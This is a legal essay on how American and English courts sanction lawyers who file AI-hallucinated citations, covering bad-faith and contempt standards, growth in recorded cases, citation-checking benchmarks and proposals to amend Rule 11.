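The disagreement over Rule 11 matters most, because federal judges have generally started the AI sanctions cases themselves, as Rodriguez found. The stricter test comes from a case that did not involve AI. After a trial, a judge had begun sanctions proceedings against a law firm for letting its client submit a false affidavit earlier in the case. Newman (2003), in *In Re Pennie & Edmonds Llp*, wrote for a divided Second Circuit that the firm was liable only if it had acted in bad faith, and the court set the sanction aside.

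When the judge acts first, a lawyer has no 21-day period to withdraw the paper. The Second Circuit therefore compared the judge's power to contempt and required a similar degree of fault. It also wanted to protect zealous advocacy, since lawyers who fear punishment for an honest misjudgment may hold back arguable claims. That concern has little force when a lawyer cites an authority that does not exist, because no client's case depends on one.

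As a result, a careless but honest lawyer in New York who files an invented case escapes a Rule 11 sanction if she corrects it as soon as someone points it out. If the other side serves a motion, she withdraws the brief in time, and if the judge acts first, he cannot find bad faith. She may still face professional discipline.

Some courts elsewhere don't leave that gap. Berman reports in *Well-Reasoned "Hallucination" Analysis* that in March 2026 a federal court in Oklahoma issued its own show-cause order to a self-represented man over eight false or misdescribed cases, and judged him by "objective reasonableness". He admitted not checking the AI's citations, which was enough for the court to find a violation. He had since spent $1,800 on a two-month AI course, but the court took that into account only when choosing the sanction. Rodriguez would amend Rule 11 to remove the bad-faith requirement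 everywhere.

The duty of candor forbids only knowing falsehoods, so an honest mistake becomes a breach only if the lawyer learns the truth and leaves the filing uncorrected. Under Rule 11, the signer's certification similarly extends to "later advocating" what the filing contains. In *Mata*, Castel held that a lawyer who fails to correct a statement in a pending motion continues to advocate it.

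### How Castel found bad faith in *Mata*

Castel had acted on his own initiative, so he could sanction the lawyers only if he found bad faith. He had to make that finding separately for each lawyer, because one lawyer's knowledge does not count as another's.

Peter LoDuca, who signed the brief, had not read any of the cases or asked Steven Schwartz how he found them. Castel wrote that an inadequate inquiry might only be unreasonable, but that signing after no inquiry at all was bad faith. LoDuca's failure was worse because he knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law and that the firm's research tools were limited. LoDuca then forwarded Avianca's warning to Schwartz without reading it, and swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written. He also got extra time by telling the court that he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away.

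Castel judged Schwartz under conscious avoidance, a doctrine from criminal law. A person who is aware of a high probability that something is true, and deliberately avoids confirming it, is treated as knowing it unless he actually believed the opposite. Being "merely negligent, foolish or mistaken" is not enough. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it. He had read Avianca's statement that the cases could not be found, and he understood from Castel's orders that the court could not find them either. Yet the April affidavit did not mention his failed search and gave no explanation for another case, *Zicherman*, that he could not locate.

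His later statements counted against him too. He told the court he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, then conceded at the hearing that he had done no other research that produced an argument. He first implied that ChatGPT's assurances had misled him. Two weeks later he said he had already suspected *Varghese* was fake when he asked whether it was real, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicion.

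Castel tied Schwartz's bad faith to the affidavit of April 25, not to the brief of March 1 that first cited the invented cases. He noted in a footnote that Schwartz may already have failed to find *Varghese* before March 1, but did not settle the point. "Poor and sloppy research would merely have been objectively unreasonable," he wrote. LoDuca did act in bad faith on March 1 because he signed without checking anything, but the same reasoning would apply if Schwartz had made up the cases himself. *Mata* therefore does not establish that a lawyer acts in bad faith whenever she files unchecked AI output. Castel added that the record would "look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it.

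### Contempt and honest belief in *Ayinde*

The English High Court faced the same problem in May 2025, when it heard two cases together to decide what to do about the lawyers. One possibility was contempt, which carries a maximum of two years in prison. In their June judgment, the judges, Sharp and Johnson, explained that negligence about whether material is false cannot amount to contempt. The lawyer must know that it is false, or lack an honest belief that it is true.

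Sarah Forey, then a trainee barrister, cited five non-existent cases while representing a homeless man seeking accommodation from the London borough of Haringey. She denied using AI. She told the first judge, Ritchie, that she had "dragged and dropped" one of the cases from a list she kept. She later deleted the list, which she said a senior colleague had advised her to do. Ritchie could not tell whether she had used AI, but he was sure that her conduct was improper and unreasonable either way, because she had included the cases without caring whether they existed. He was less sure that she had been negligent, which he linked to the possibility that she had copied AI output without checking it.

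Sharp and Johnson thought Forey had either deliberately included fake citations or used AI and lied about it in a signed statement. Either would be contempt. They noticed that the disputed passage spelled "emphasized" the American way, although she used the English spelling in her letters. They held that the threshold for contempt proceedings was met, but did not start any because some of the facts would have been hard to resolve in a summary hearing, she was very junior, and there were open questions about her supervision. They referred her to her regulator instead.

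The second explanation leads to contempt only if Forey's denial was dishonest. She had suggested in a late statement that she might have relied on AI summaries in ordinary search results without realising what they were. If so, her denial was wrong but honest. She offered no evidence that the five cases came from such a summary, and her lawyer did not directly argue it, so the court had good reason not to accept it. Another lawyer in her position might be able to prove it, and then the two explanations would not cover every possibility.

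The other case was a claim for £89.4 million against a Qatari bank. The claimant, Hamad Al-Haroun, had done legal research with AI and other online tools, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, put the research into a witness statement without checking it. Of 45 citations before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One fake decision was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, who was dealing with the application. Sharp and Johnson took this as a sign of honesty, since a deliberate attempt to fool her "was always going to fail". They called Hussain's failure to check "lamentable" and referred him to his regulator, but found no basis for contempt.

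Much like LoDuca, Hussain had made no inquiry of his own. Under Castel's reasoning that could have counted as bad faith, but in England his honest belief protected him from contempt. He could still face discipline, and English courts can order wasted costs for plain negligence, so English judges have less need to call a careless lawyer dishonest.

Fault can also be hard to prove. In an earlier case that Sharp and Johnson describe, two people without a lawyer relied on a summary of a non-existent appeal court decision. Mr Justice Kerr decided "somewhat reluctantly" not to begin contempt proceedings. He doubted that a judge could be sure, to the criminal standard, that they knew the summary was fake, and nobody could force them to say who had given it to them.

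### The order against Tricia Lindsay

In April 2026 Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein, who sits in the same federal district as Castel, used a similar process of elimination in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*. *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh in Reason, quotes the order at length. Tricia Lindsay, the plaintiff's lawyer, had signed two briefs that cited numerous non-existent cases. Gorenstein counted only citations that someone or something must have made up, and set aside typing errors, wrong case names and even real cases on the right topic whose holdings she had completely misdescribed.

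He ordered Lindsay to describe in detail how she had drafted the briefs. She described her "typical" process, which included checking each citation by hand against legal databases. Gorenstein pointed out that this would have exposed every fake immediately. She blamed typing errors, misread secondary sources and the limits of database searches, but did not show how any of these could produce a nonexistent case.

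He concluded that there were "only two plausible explanations": a person had deliberately made up the citations, or an AI system had generated them. Lindsay had sworn that nobody helped her and that no computer system beyond standard research and word-processing software had played a substantive role. She later said that the citations "may very well have been generated" by AI features in LexisNexis, but did not say which features or how. Gorenstein found that she had used an AI program without checking its output.

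That finding identifies the source of the citations but not what Lindsay was thinking. Of the two explanations, only AI allows for an honest mistake. Gorenstein nevertheless found bad faith, for several reasons. Lindsay had evaded his questions. Two months after his first show-cause order, she filed an appeal brief with two more fabricated citations, and in October 2025 she filed objections with another eight suspect ones. These are good reasons, and they resemble Castel's, because they concern what she did after she had been warned.

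Gorenstein also gave a much broader reason, quoting an earlier decision that "presenting AI-generated hallucinations as valid caselaw constitutes subjective bad faith". Taken literally, this would abolish the *Pennie* requirement in AI cases, because the filing itself would prove bad faith. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $1,500 Sanction Over Fabricated Cites* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Albany took a similar approach that month, finding that a lawyer acted in bad faith by failing to make sure his brief contained no fabricated citations.

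Judges in the same circuit have not always agreed. In *United States v. Cohen*, the Southern District of New York (2024) issued a show-cause order to a lawyer who had cited three non-existent cases. Rodriguez lists *Cohen* among the decisions in which judges did not sanction lawyers who had unwittingly used fictitious cases.

### Is unchecked use reckless in itself?

The case for treating the filing of unchecked AI output as reckless begins with how well known the risk is. English regulators and the barristers' professional body had all published warnings by January 2024, and the barristers' guidance described even inadvertent misleading as "incompetent and grossly negligent". In June 2025 Sharp and Johnson called the risks "now well known". A judge wrote in a 2026 American order, quoted in Reason's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff*, that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse".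 On this view, a lawyer who files unchecked output today must have known the risk and taken it anyway.

But a judge who says a lawyer "must have known" may be inferring from the publicity that the lawyer did know, which is an ordinary way of proving a state of mind. Or the judge may mean that the lawyer should have known, which is negligence. The inference gets stronger every year as the risk gets more publicity, but it is not necessarily true of every lawyer.

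Conscious avoidance requires even more, because she must be aware of a high probability of error. At the 6.57 percent error rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, a brief with 30 unchecked citations would have about an 87 percent chance of containing at least one false one, if the errors were independent. At the 1.23 percent they measured for the best GPT-4o release, the chance would be about 31 percent. In both briefs, though, any particular citation would probably be real. Whether she is aware of a high probability therefore depends on the model, on whether the question is about one citation or the whole brief, and on whether she has any idea of the error rate, which few lawyers would.

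A better argument for bad faith does not depend on error rates. Someone who signs a filing certifies that she formed her belief in it after a reasonable inquiry. If she knows she made no inquiry, she knows that part of the certification is false, even if she sincerely believes the cases are real. Castel cited a similar decision, in which people claimed personal knowledge they knew they did not have. This argument would explain his finding against LoDuca. It also applies equally when no AI is involved, as when a partner signs a colleague's brief without reading a case or asking a question.

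However, this argument applies only to a lawyer who knows she has not made an inquiry. Schwartz thought asking ChatGPT was legal research, and a lawyer who opens half of the cited cases has made an inquiry, though a poor one.

Even when a careless lawyer deserves a sanction, it matters whether the court calls her conduct bad faith. That finding can follow her for years, and other people will read it as a finding that she lied. If the unchecked filing is already bad faith, she also has less to gain from admitting the mistake at once, and *Mata*, *Jimenez-Fogarty* and *Ayinde* all became much worse because of what the lawyers said afterwards.

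A court that wants to punish carelessness on its own initiative should say so openly, as the Oklahoma court did. Alternatively, the rule-makers could adopt Rodriguez's amendment. While *Pennie* stands, judges in the Second Circuit cannot punish carelessness on their own initiative, which may be why some have stretched the meaning of bad faith.

### A beginner, a repeat offender and a trusting subscriber

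Suppose a lawyer uses a chatbot for the first time, thinks it searches a database, and files its output without checking it. Her inquiry was unreasonable, so she fails an objective standard. If unchecked use is reckless in itself, she is also reckless in 2026, even if she didn't know the risk. A 2026 order reproduced on the news site Spill suggests that such lawyers still exist. The judge found that lawyers with an exemplary record had used new tools "without actually understanding those tools or the dangers they present". He was disappointed by an article they had written about the episode, but he accepted their repentance as sincere and ended the proceedings without a sanction. If he had applied Gorenstein's quotation literally, he would have had to find bad faith before he could forgive them.

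A lawyer who has already been caught is much easier to judge. Steven Feldman, who defended a company in a trademark case in New York, filed a brief in June 2025 that Failla, the trial judge, described as "peppered with false citations". He filed documents with non-existent cases or misattributed quotations three times in all. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* reports that Failla concluded he "has not, and apparently cannot, learn from his mistakes" and entered judgment against his client. After the first warning, a lawyer knows that his method produces false citations. If he uses it again without checking, he is reckless on any definition, and a court could reasonably find conscious avoidance.

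Even then, recklessness is not always dishonesty. Reason quotes an order about a Mr. Wilkins, who was reckless but not dishonest. He knew the risks of AI and still relied entirely on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to repair his brief. The judge found this "difficult to fathom" and sanctioned him, but praised his candor and honesty.

The lawyer who trusted a reputable research product is the hardest of these to call reckless. In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal*, a federal court in California issued a show-cause order to a lawyer who had cited a non-existent case. He answered that he had used Lexis+ AI, an assistant from the publisher LexisNexis, and believed in good faith that its authorities were accurate. Rodriguez recounts that the court sanctioned him, replying that good-faith use "is no excuse", even on a reputable platform. The result is defensible under an objective standard, because LexisNexis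 told users to check any citation that appeared without a link. Gunder also cites a 2024 study in which legal research tools, including this one, hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time.

It would be much harder to show that the lawyer saw the danger and ignored it. LexisNexis launched the product in 2023 and promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Sharp and Johnson warned about freely available tools such as ChatGPT, and said lawyers should check AI output against sources that included the databases of reputable legal publishers. A lawyer who read that advice could easily conclude that an AI tool sold by such a publisher was safe. A saved search showing that the false citation came with a working link would be strong evidence that the lawyer believed it. Lindsay also blamed LexisNexis, but she never gave the court an example of its software producing a false citation.

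## The argument that AI needs rules of its own

The lawyer who trusted Lexis+ AI broke an old rule in a way that was barely possible before 2023. People who want AI-specific rules think that such errors are now common and that courts wrongly treat them as ordinary carelessness. They argue that AI makes false citations easy to produce and therefore numerous, and that the general rules have not deterred people from filing them. They also argue that the false citations are harder to spot, that fluent text makes users less wary, and that the burden of checking falls on other people. They add that prompts can expose confidential information.

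Any of these claims could be true without justifying a separate rule. A court could respond with a duty that only AI users owe, a heavier penalty for AI errors, or better enforcement of existing duties. A special duty or penalty makes sense only if the problem depends on the tool. If the problem is something visible in the filing, such as an invented quotation, a rule against invented quotations covers it whether a person or an AI wrote it.

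### Cheap to produce

The prisoner who cited *Aesop v. Fables* had to write each of his made-up decisions himself. A federal judge in Mississippi, whom Rodriguez quotes, complained of a "creation-response imbalance" in which a party can now create "a fake legal brief at the click of a button", while the opponent and the court must check each name, citation and point of law. In *Mattox*, an Oklahoma case, one side's eleven filings contained 28 false or misleading citations.

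Better models won't necessarily reduce the total number of false citations. Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations into each document and draw them from less famous cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 models had more than 500 later citations, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o model. If a draft grows from 10 citations to 30 while the error rate halves, it contains 50 percent more false citations.

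The error rates themselves are hard to compare. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 test in which models hallucinated between 58 and 88 percent of the time on direct questions about federal cases, but those models are long out of date. In November 2026 Naboulsi reported a fabrication rate of 17.87 percent for legal questions when the prompt did not mention citations, the lowest rate of any field tested. When the prompt asked for citations, the rate for law rose above that for academic questions and came within a point of that for medicine, partly because the models then offered more citations per answer in law than in either of the other fields. The true legal rate could be higher, since Naboulsi did not count unverifiable citations as fabricated, and these were far more common in law than in academic work.

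Naboulsi tested openly available models, Demir tested mostly cheap models, and Liu and colleagues tested the default models in free ChatGPT up to late 2025. None of the three tested the strongest systems of late 2026, but their results are enough to support the claim that false citations are still easy to produce with tools that many people use.

That claim supports spending more on enforcement. It gives much weaker support to a special duty, because a lawyer who uses AI and checks the result adds no false citations to the total.

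### What the case count measures

Damien Charlotin, a Paris lawyer and researcher profiled in Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), keeps the best-known list of court decisions about hallucinated material. Around the end of May 2025 it held 129 cases from 12 countries, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. On December 29, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the figure at 712, about 90 percent of them from that year. The list reached about 806 in mid-January 2026 and 1,398 in early May, when Charlotin still described it as a work in progress. It held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States, when the company Vaquill consulted it on October 12. An October 2026 paper by Demir gives the latest figure, 2,203 cases, 1,264 of them from 2026.

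Based on these figures, the list grew by about five cases a day in 2026, roughly twice the pace of the second half of 2025. The pace was about the same before and after early May. A separate British tracker, kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Charlotin normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though he makes some exceptions, which he calls "a judgment call". Often nobody has established which tool was responsible. In early May 2026, the list gave the AI tool only as "Implied" for 42 of its 50 newest decisions. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that offenders most often used chatbots, but this can be known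 only for the minority who admitted which tool they used or whose tool a court identified.

Do the numbers show that sanctions have failed to deter? The number of recorded cases, C, is the product of four things:

$$C = N \times p \times d \times r$$

Here N is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, p is the share of them that contain an uncaught false citation, d is the share of those that a court notices and discusses, and r is the share of the resulting decisions that reach the database. Sanctions are meant to lower p. If they cut p in half over a year while N, d and r each rose by 50 percent, the count would still grow by about 70 percent.

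Lawyers' use of AI, judges' scrutiny of filings and the reporting of errors have probably all risen. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54 percent of lawyers at private American firms were already using generative AI at work. Judges who have met one fake case presumably look harder for the next, and a Texas federal court has told parties that it expects them to report such errors. Reporting has clearly improved. By October 2026 the database held 939 decisions from before 2026, over 200 more than its total at the end of 2025, and those additions lengthened the list without any new misconduct.

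The count can also understate the problem. Gunder suspects that lawyers have quietly withdrawn dozens of AI-tainted filings during Rule 11's 21-day period, and those would leave no decision to record.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* describes an audit of 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences, in which the share with hallucinated references rose from 0.28 percent in 2024 to 2.59 percent in 2025. Rule 11 does not cover conference papers, so the audit is not evidence about legal deterrence. It does suggest that the spread of AI can sharply increase hallucinated references even when the rules stay the same.

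Nobody knows the comparable rate for court filings. A yearly random sample of briefs from one court would provide it, but the checking would have to be very accurate. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) retracts its first finding that 17 percent of references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated, because the software had extracted and classified references incorrectly. A second audit, using the source files of 50 surveys, found about 0.14 percent.

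Repeat offenders are more direct evidence that some penalties failed to deter some people, because they filed fake cases again after a warning. Even if the error rate is falling, courts still have to deal with each false citation that reaches them, so the growing caseload justifies better enforcement.

### Fakes that survive a quick look

An invented holding attributed to a real case is much harder to catch than an invented case, which a search usually exposes. According to Demir's account of Charlotin's data, 933 of the 2,203 matters involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for. Taranukhin and Shwartz warn that citation checks often test only whether the source exists.

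Some fake citations have persuaded judges. Michael Wilner, who handled a dispute with the insurer State Farm in California, admitted that the authorities cited in a brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him. He then looked them up and found that they did not exist. In Georgia, a trial judge issued a divorce order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on non-existent cases. An appeals court discovered the fake cases and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court suspected that AI was involved but made no finding on that question.

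The subtlety of these errors would matter less if software could catch them. To test whether it can, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 passages from appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements of case holdings that language models had written. On a test set of 390 items, they measured what share of each system's warnings were correct (precision) and what share of the errors it found (recall).

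| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search tools | 36.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5 with search tools | 40.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search tools | 16.9% | 66.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% |

With search tools, GPT-5 found 95.2 percent of altered quotations and 83.2 percent of misdescribed holdings, but only 52.8 percent of wrong page numbers. Software that has the text of an opinion can find a misquotation that a hurried clerk would miss. Page numbers are harder to check because free databases often lack them.

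False alarms are the bigger obstacle. About a quarter of the citations in the full benchmark contained an error, surely far more than in ordinary briefs. Judging by its scores, Claude Code wrongly flagged around 6 percent of the correct ones. At the same rates, it would give about 13 correct warnings and 63 wrong ones for 1,000 citations with only 20 false ones among them. This is a rough estimate, since it treats every flagged passage as one citation, but it shows why a court could not sanction anyone based on a detector's warning alone.

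Some of the false alarms come from gaps in CourtListener, the free database the systems searched. Gemini flagged 65.9 percent of the genuine citations missing from it, and GPT-5 flagged 25 percent.

Demir also tested a cheaper kind of check, "decision models", which return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. The most cautious one, Jev, still chose a wrong holding in 30.1 percent of the items where no option was right, and it rejected the correct holding in 26.2 percent of the others. But accepting a text-generating model's answer only when a decision model agreed with it halved wrong citations. Jev costs under four cents per thousand questions, so a filer could afford to run such a check on every brief and review the disagreements by hand.

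Courts have a reason to punish errors more heavily when they are hard to detect. If courts catch half of all invented cases but only a tenth of invented quotations, the fine for an invented quotation would need to be five times as large to equally deter a lawyer who weighs the expected cost. But the extra penalty depends on the type of error, and a quotation made up by a person is no easier to detect than one made up by a chatbot.

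### Trust in fluent text

Several people caught with fake cases have said that the tool gave them no reason to doubt it. Steven Schwartz "could not fathom" that ChatGPT would invent cases. Jae Lee told the Second Circuit that ChatGPT had given her reliable information before. In *United States v. Cohen*, Michael Cohen sent his lawyer three cases from Google's Bard, which he understood to be a "super-charged search engine".

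All three were explaining themselves to a judge, so they had an incentive to say that the software fooled them. *Cohen* also complicates the point because David Schwartz, the lawyer who filed the cases, did not know that AI was involved, so he was not impressed by fluent AI text. He thought that another lawyer helping Cohen had found the cases, and he trusted her reputation. The court called this "extreme carelessness" at most.

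However, AI creates some new risks. The lawyer in *Mattox* said he had used ChatGPT to make his writing more persuasive and had not checked the citations after the program altered them. A human editor polishing a paragraph seldom replaces its citations with invented ones. A lawyer who checks her citations and then has a chatbot improve the style may therefore file errors that were not in the draft she checked.

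Users may also receive AI text without asking for it. The English prosecutor Ravinder Dhillon cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court, according to a November 2026 Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Two senior judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

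To avoid these traps, people need advice to check citations after the last edit and not to treat the paragraph at the top of a search page as a source. Courts and professional bodies can give that advice without creating a new duty. A rule triggered by "using AI" would work badly for someone like Dhillon, who may have thought she was only using a search engine.

### Who pays for the checking

A lawyer who skips the check saves time, but her opponent and the judge then have to do the work. Courts have sometimes made lawyers pay for this. Rodriguez reports that the plaintiff's lawyer in *ByoPlanet*, a set of four Florida cases, had to pay the defendants $85,567.75 in fees and costs, and that the award in *Mattox* was $23,495.90. Both amounts are far above $7,500, the largest individual fine in his sample.

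The burden is heaviest for opponents who have no lawyer. According to Liu and colleagues, commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 per query, and the official federal records system charges by the page. In Canada, the free national service CanLII holds nearly all recent judgments, and a tribunal there said that checking a case takes "a simple search on CanLII". Part of the cost of checking therefore depends on how a country publishes its law, and free access would reduce it for everyone.

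Rule 11 does a poor job of covering this cost. Under the rule, a court can make the offender pay the other side's legal fees only if that side filed a motion, and the offender can defeat the motion by withdrawing the paper in time. An opponent who spent two days proving that a case does not exist may get nothing. Judges can sometimes use other powers. The *ByoPlanet* court also relied on its inherent power, its local rules and a federal statute about lawyers who multiply proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously".

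This is a real defect, but the opponent would lose the same two days if a person had invented the case. The defect calls for a rule that makes the offender pay, whether or not she used AI.

### What users type into the prompt

The danger to confidential information is different because it can arise even when the filing has no errors. A lawyer may paste a client's medical records into a public chatbot, then check every sentence of the resulting brief before filing it. Rule 11 concerns the brief she signed, so it does not cover her disclosure of the records.

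Clients can also harm their own cases by using chatbots. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York held that attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps conversations between lawyer and client out of court, does not protect conversations with chatbots. Someone who rehearses her case with a chatbot could therefore be creating evidence for the other side.

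Some judges have acted on the risk to confidentiality. Gunder describes an order in which a judge of the US Court of International Trade asks lawyers to certify that their use of AI has not disclosed confidential or business information to anyone unauthorised. Two bankruptcy judges in Oklahoma require something similar.

Confidentiality is the strongest argument for AI-specific guidance, because a lawyer needs to know what a particular provider stores and who can read it. But lawyers already owe their clients confidentiality when they use email, cloud storage or an outside translator, and that duty covers chatbots too. Confidentiality also has little to do with how a court should judge a false citation.

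### Gunder and Rodriguez on Rule 11

Gunder and Rodriguez both think Rule 11 is inadequate, but they disagree about why people break it. Gunder uses the law professor Charles Yablon's classification of offenders as tricksters, idealists, gamblers and "slackers". She puts the typical AI offender among the slackers, who neglect their research out of laziness or inexperience and gain nothing from it. Slackers withdraw a bad filing as soon as somebody points it out, so the 21-day period protects them. Yablon doubted that heavier sanctions would change their behaviour much, because they are already acting against their own interests.

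Rodriguez treats the same people as rational. In his account, they weigh the money they save by not checking against the expected punishment, and deterrence depends on how certain, severe and swift that punishment is. If he is right, larger and faster sanctions should work, whereas Gunder's view implies that a warning should work better.

Each is probably right about different people. In early 2023 most users didn't know that a chatbot could invent a case, and a fine can't deter people from taking a risk they don't know about. A lawyer who skips the check in late 2026 is more likely to be taking that risk knowingly. But 28 of the 50 newest decisions on Charlotin's list in early May involved people without a lawyer, who are less likely to have heard of the sanctions in earlier cases.

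Gunder predicted that negligent users would escape Rule 11. She was only partly right, since Rodriguez lists more than forty instances in which lawyers were sanctioned under the rule for hallucinated law. By his account, most appeals courts apply an objective standard even when the judge initiates the sanctions. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits require conduct "akin to contempt", a phrase from the 1993 committee's notes, and only the Second has expressly required bad faith. Gunder's point about the 21-day period is harder to test because it concerns cases that nobody hears about.

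She does not draft an amendment. She writes that one would require removing parts of the 1993 revision, which she considers unlikely because judges like Rule 11. In a 2005 survey, more than 80 percent of 278 federal trial judges said it was "just right as it now stands". If a court wants to act anyway, she recommends a local rule, adopted after public comment, that neither bans AI nor requires anyone to disclose it. Under this rule, people could use AI as long as they met their obligations under Rule 11, and they would take on no new duties. The public consultation would itself spread the warning.

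Rodriguez does draft an amendment, and despite his article's title its text never mentions AI.

| Subject | Rule 11 now | Rodriguez's text |
|---|---|---|
| 21-day period | Protects a signer who withdraws or corrects the paper | Does not apply to papers with "non-existent legal authorities"; withdrawal may still affect the sanction |
| Fault when the judge acts first | Not stated, and courts disagree | The same objective standard of reasonableness as on a motion |
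| Size of the sanction | "Limited to" what deters | "Tailored to" what deters |
| Other side's legal fees | Only on a motion, and if deterrence requires it | On a motion or the judge's own initiative, to compensate for financial harm |

A party that uses the exception to the 21-day period would have to swear to the steps it took to find the disputed authorities. AI appears only in the guidance that Rodriguez wants the advisory committee to issue with the rule. That guidance would explain that a user must confirm that each authority exists and supports the point, and must review AI-generated arguments for logic, clarity and merit.

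The exception should be reworded. According to Rodriguez's note, it removes protection for fictitious citations, quotations and other false statements of law, but the text covers only "non-existent legal authorities". Hersh's invented quotations came from real decisions, so a court that read the text literally would still have to give her 21 days. It could also deny the 21 days to someone who mistyped a volume number, because no authority exists at that citation either. The objective standard would probably protect that person from a sanction, but not from the cost of answering the motion. Naming invented quotations in the text and excluding clerical errors would solve both problems.

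Removing the 21-day period would also weaken a lawyer's incentive to withdraw fake cases quickly. Rodriguez imagines a lawyer called Hillary who discovers fake cases in her opponent's brief and must keep quiet while the opponent decides whether to withdraw them. Rodriguez overstates her difficulty, since the rule delays only her motion for sanctions, and he accepts that she can expose the cases in her own brief at the cost of her fees. The present rule gives her opponent a strong reason to withdraw the cases before the judge relies on them, whereas under the amendment he would know only that withdrawing them might reduce his punishment.

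## Technology-neutral and technology-specific law

Rodriguez's amendment would change Rule 11 because of AI without mentioning AI. Lawyers have argued since the 1990s, beginning with the internet, over whether a new technology calls for a general rule like this or one specific to the technology. Part of the disagreement comes from people using "neutral" in several ways.

### What "neutral" can mean

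A technology-neutral rule, in the plainest sense, states a duty or a result without naming a particular technology. Rule 11 is an example, since it covers any paper that someone signs and files. People also call a rule neutral if it treats competing technologies equally. When the European Union made neutrality a principle of telecommunications law in 2002, a main aim was to stop regulators favouring one kind of network over another. Others use the term for a rule that will last because it doesn't depend on a device that may soon disappear.

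A technology-neutral rule can have different effects as technology changes. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, a party who offers a video needs only enough proof for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. In minutes included in Judge Jesse Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), the rule's drafters agree that a witness who recognises the people in the video can be enough. That was a fair safeguard when convincing fake footage was expensive to make. But a witness can sincerely recognise someone in a deepfake (a fake recording made with AI), so the same wording now lets in more fakes. To restore the earlier protection, the committee would have to change the rule, and its working draft names generative AI.

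A law about telegrams stopped mattering when people stopped sending them. A law that tells everyone to act reasonably will never become obsolete, but this durability has its own drawback, because it depends on leaving a judge to decide each time what the law requires.

### The law of the horse

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, made the classic argument for general law in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996). Many court cases involve horses, because people sell them, race them, get kicked by them and sue vets over them. Easterbrook argued that a course collecting those cases would teach very little, because the principles come from contract, tort and property law, and a student who knows those can work out the horse cases. He thought the same of the internet, and warned that lawmakers are especially likely to make mistakes when a technology is changing fast.

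Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that law controls behaviour alongside social norms, prices and the physical or technical design of a place. A ban on selling pornography to children achieved less online than in shops, because a shopkeeper could see that a customer was a child and a website in 1999 could not.

Lessig's point explains how Rule 11 could protect courts less without changing. Chatbots removed the effort of inventing a case, so courts have to rely more on the rule to prevent invented citations. A court could restore some of that effort without mentioning AI, for instance by requiring every filer to attach or link to each decision she cites.

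### Arguments over general wording

Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch law professor, distinguished several meanings of neutrality in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006). He treated neutral wording as a good starting point that lawmakers may have to abandon if it leaves people unsure what the law requires. Lawmakers can also combine neutral and specific rules. A general statute can leave the details to lower-level rules that are easier to change, and a specific rule can carry an expiry date.

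In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), the American privacy scholar Paul Ohm argued that surveillance laws should name the technologies they cover, so that police must return to the legislature for power over a new one and the public can debate it. A law covering every kind of communication extends police power without that debate. His argument is strongest for laws that give the state power over people. Rule 11 instead restrains people who file papers in court, and few would want them to be free to cite invented cases until a legislature had debated the software that produced them.

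Brad Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), which is mainly about copyright, warns that technology-neutral laws can be too broad. Lawmakers who write for technologies that do not exist yet can't know everything their words will cover, so they may restrict things they never considered and leave courts to sort out the result. That danger is small for fabricated citations, because it is hard to imagine a future drafting tool that would make citing a non-existent case acceptable.

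Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* is a recent defense of general law. He describes a cycle, repeated from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, fear it, and then legislate. He argues that legislators know too little about where a technology is going, that large companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, and that agencies struggle to update rules. One of his examples is Mississippi's age-verification law for social media, after which the small platform Bluesky stopped operating in the state. He wants legal change in response to technology to be "rare, modest, and general", with judges adapting old principles case by case.

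Some of this doesn't apply to court rules, because judges dominate the committees that write them and a certificate about citations is unlikely to drive a small AI company out of business. But Dickinson's point about updating does apply, since a rule that names a technology can easily be out of date by the time it takes effect. Even if the evidence committee had published its deepfake draft in the summer of 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028.

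### Does the technology expose a gap?

Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, think lawyers waste effort on whether a technology is "exceptional". They propose starting with the kind of uncertainty it creates:

- **Application:** it is unclear whether or how existing law applies. There may seem to be no rule, or several that overlap.
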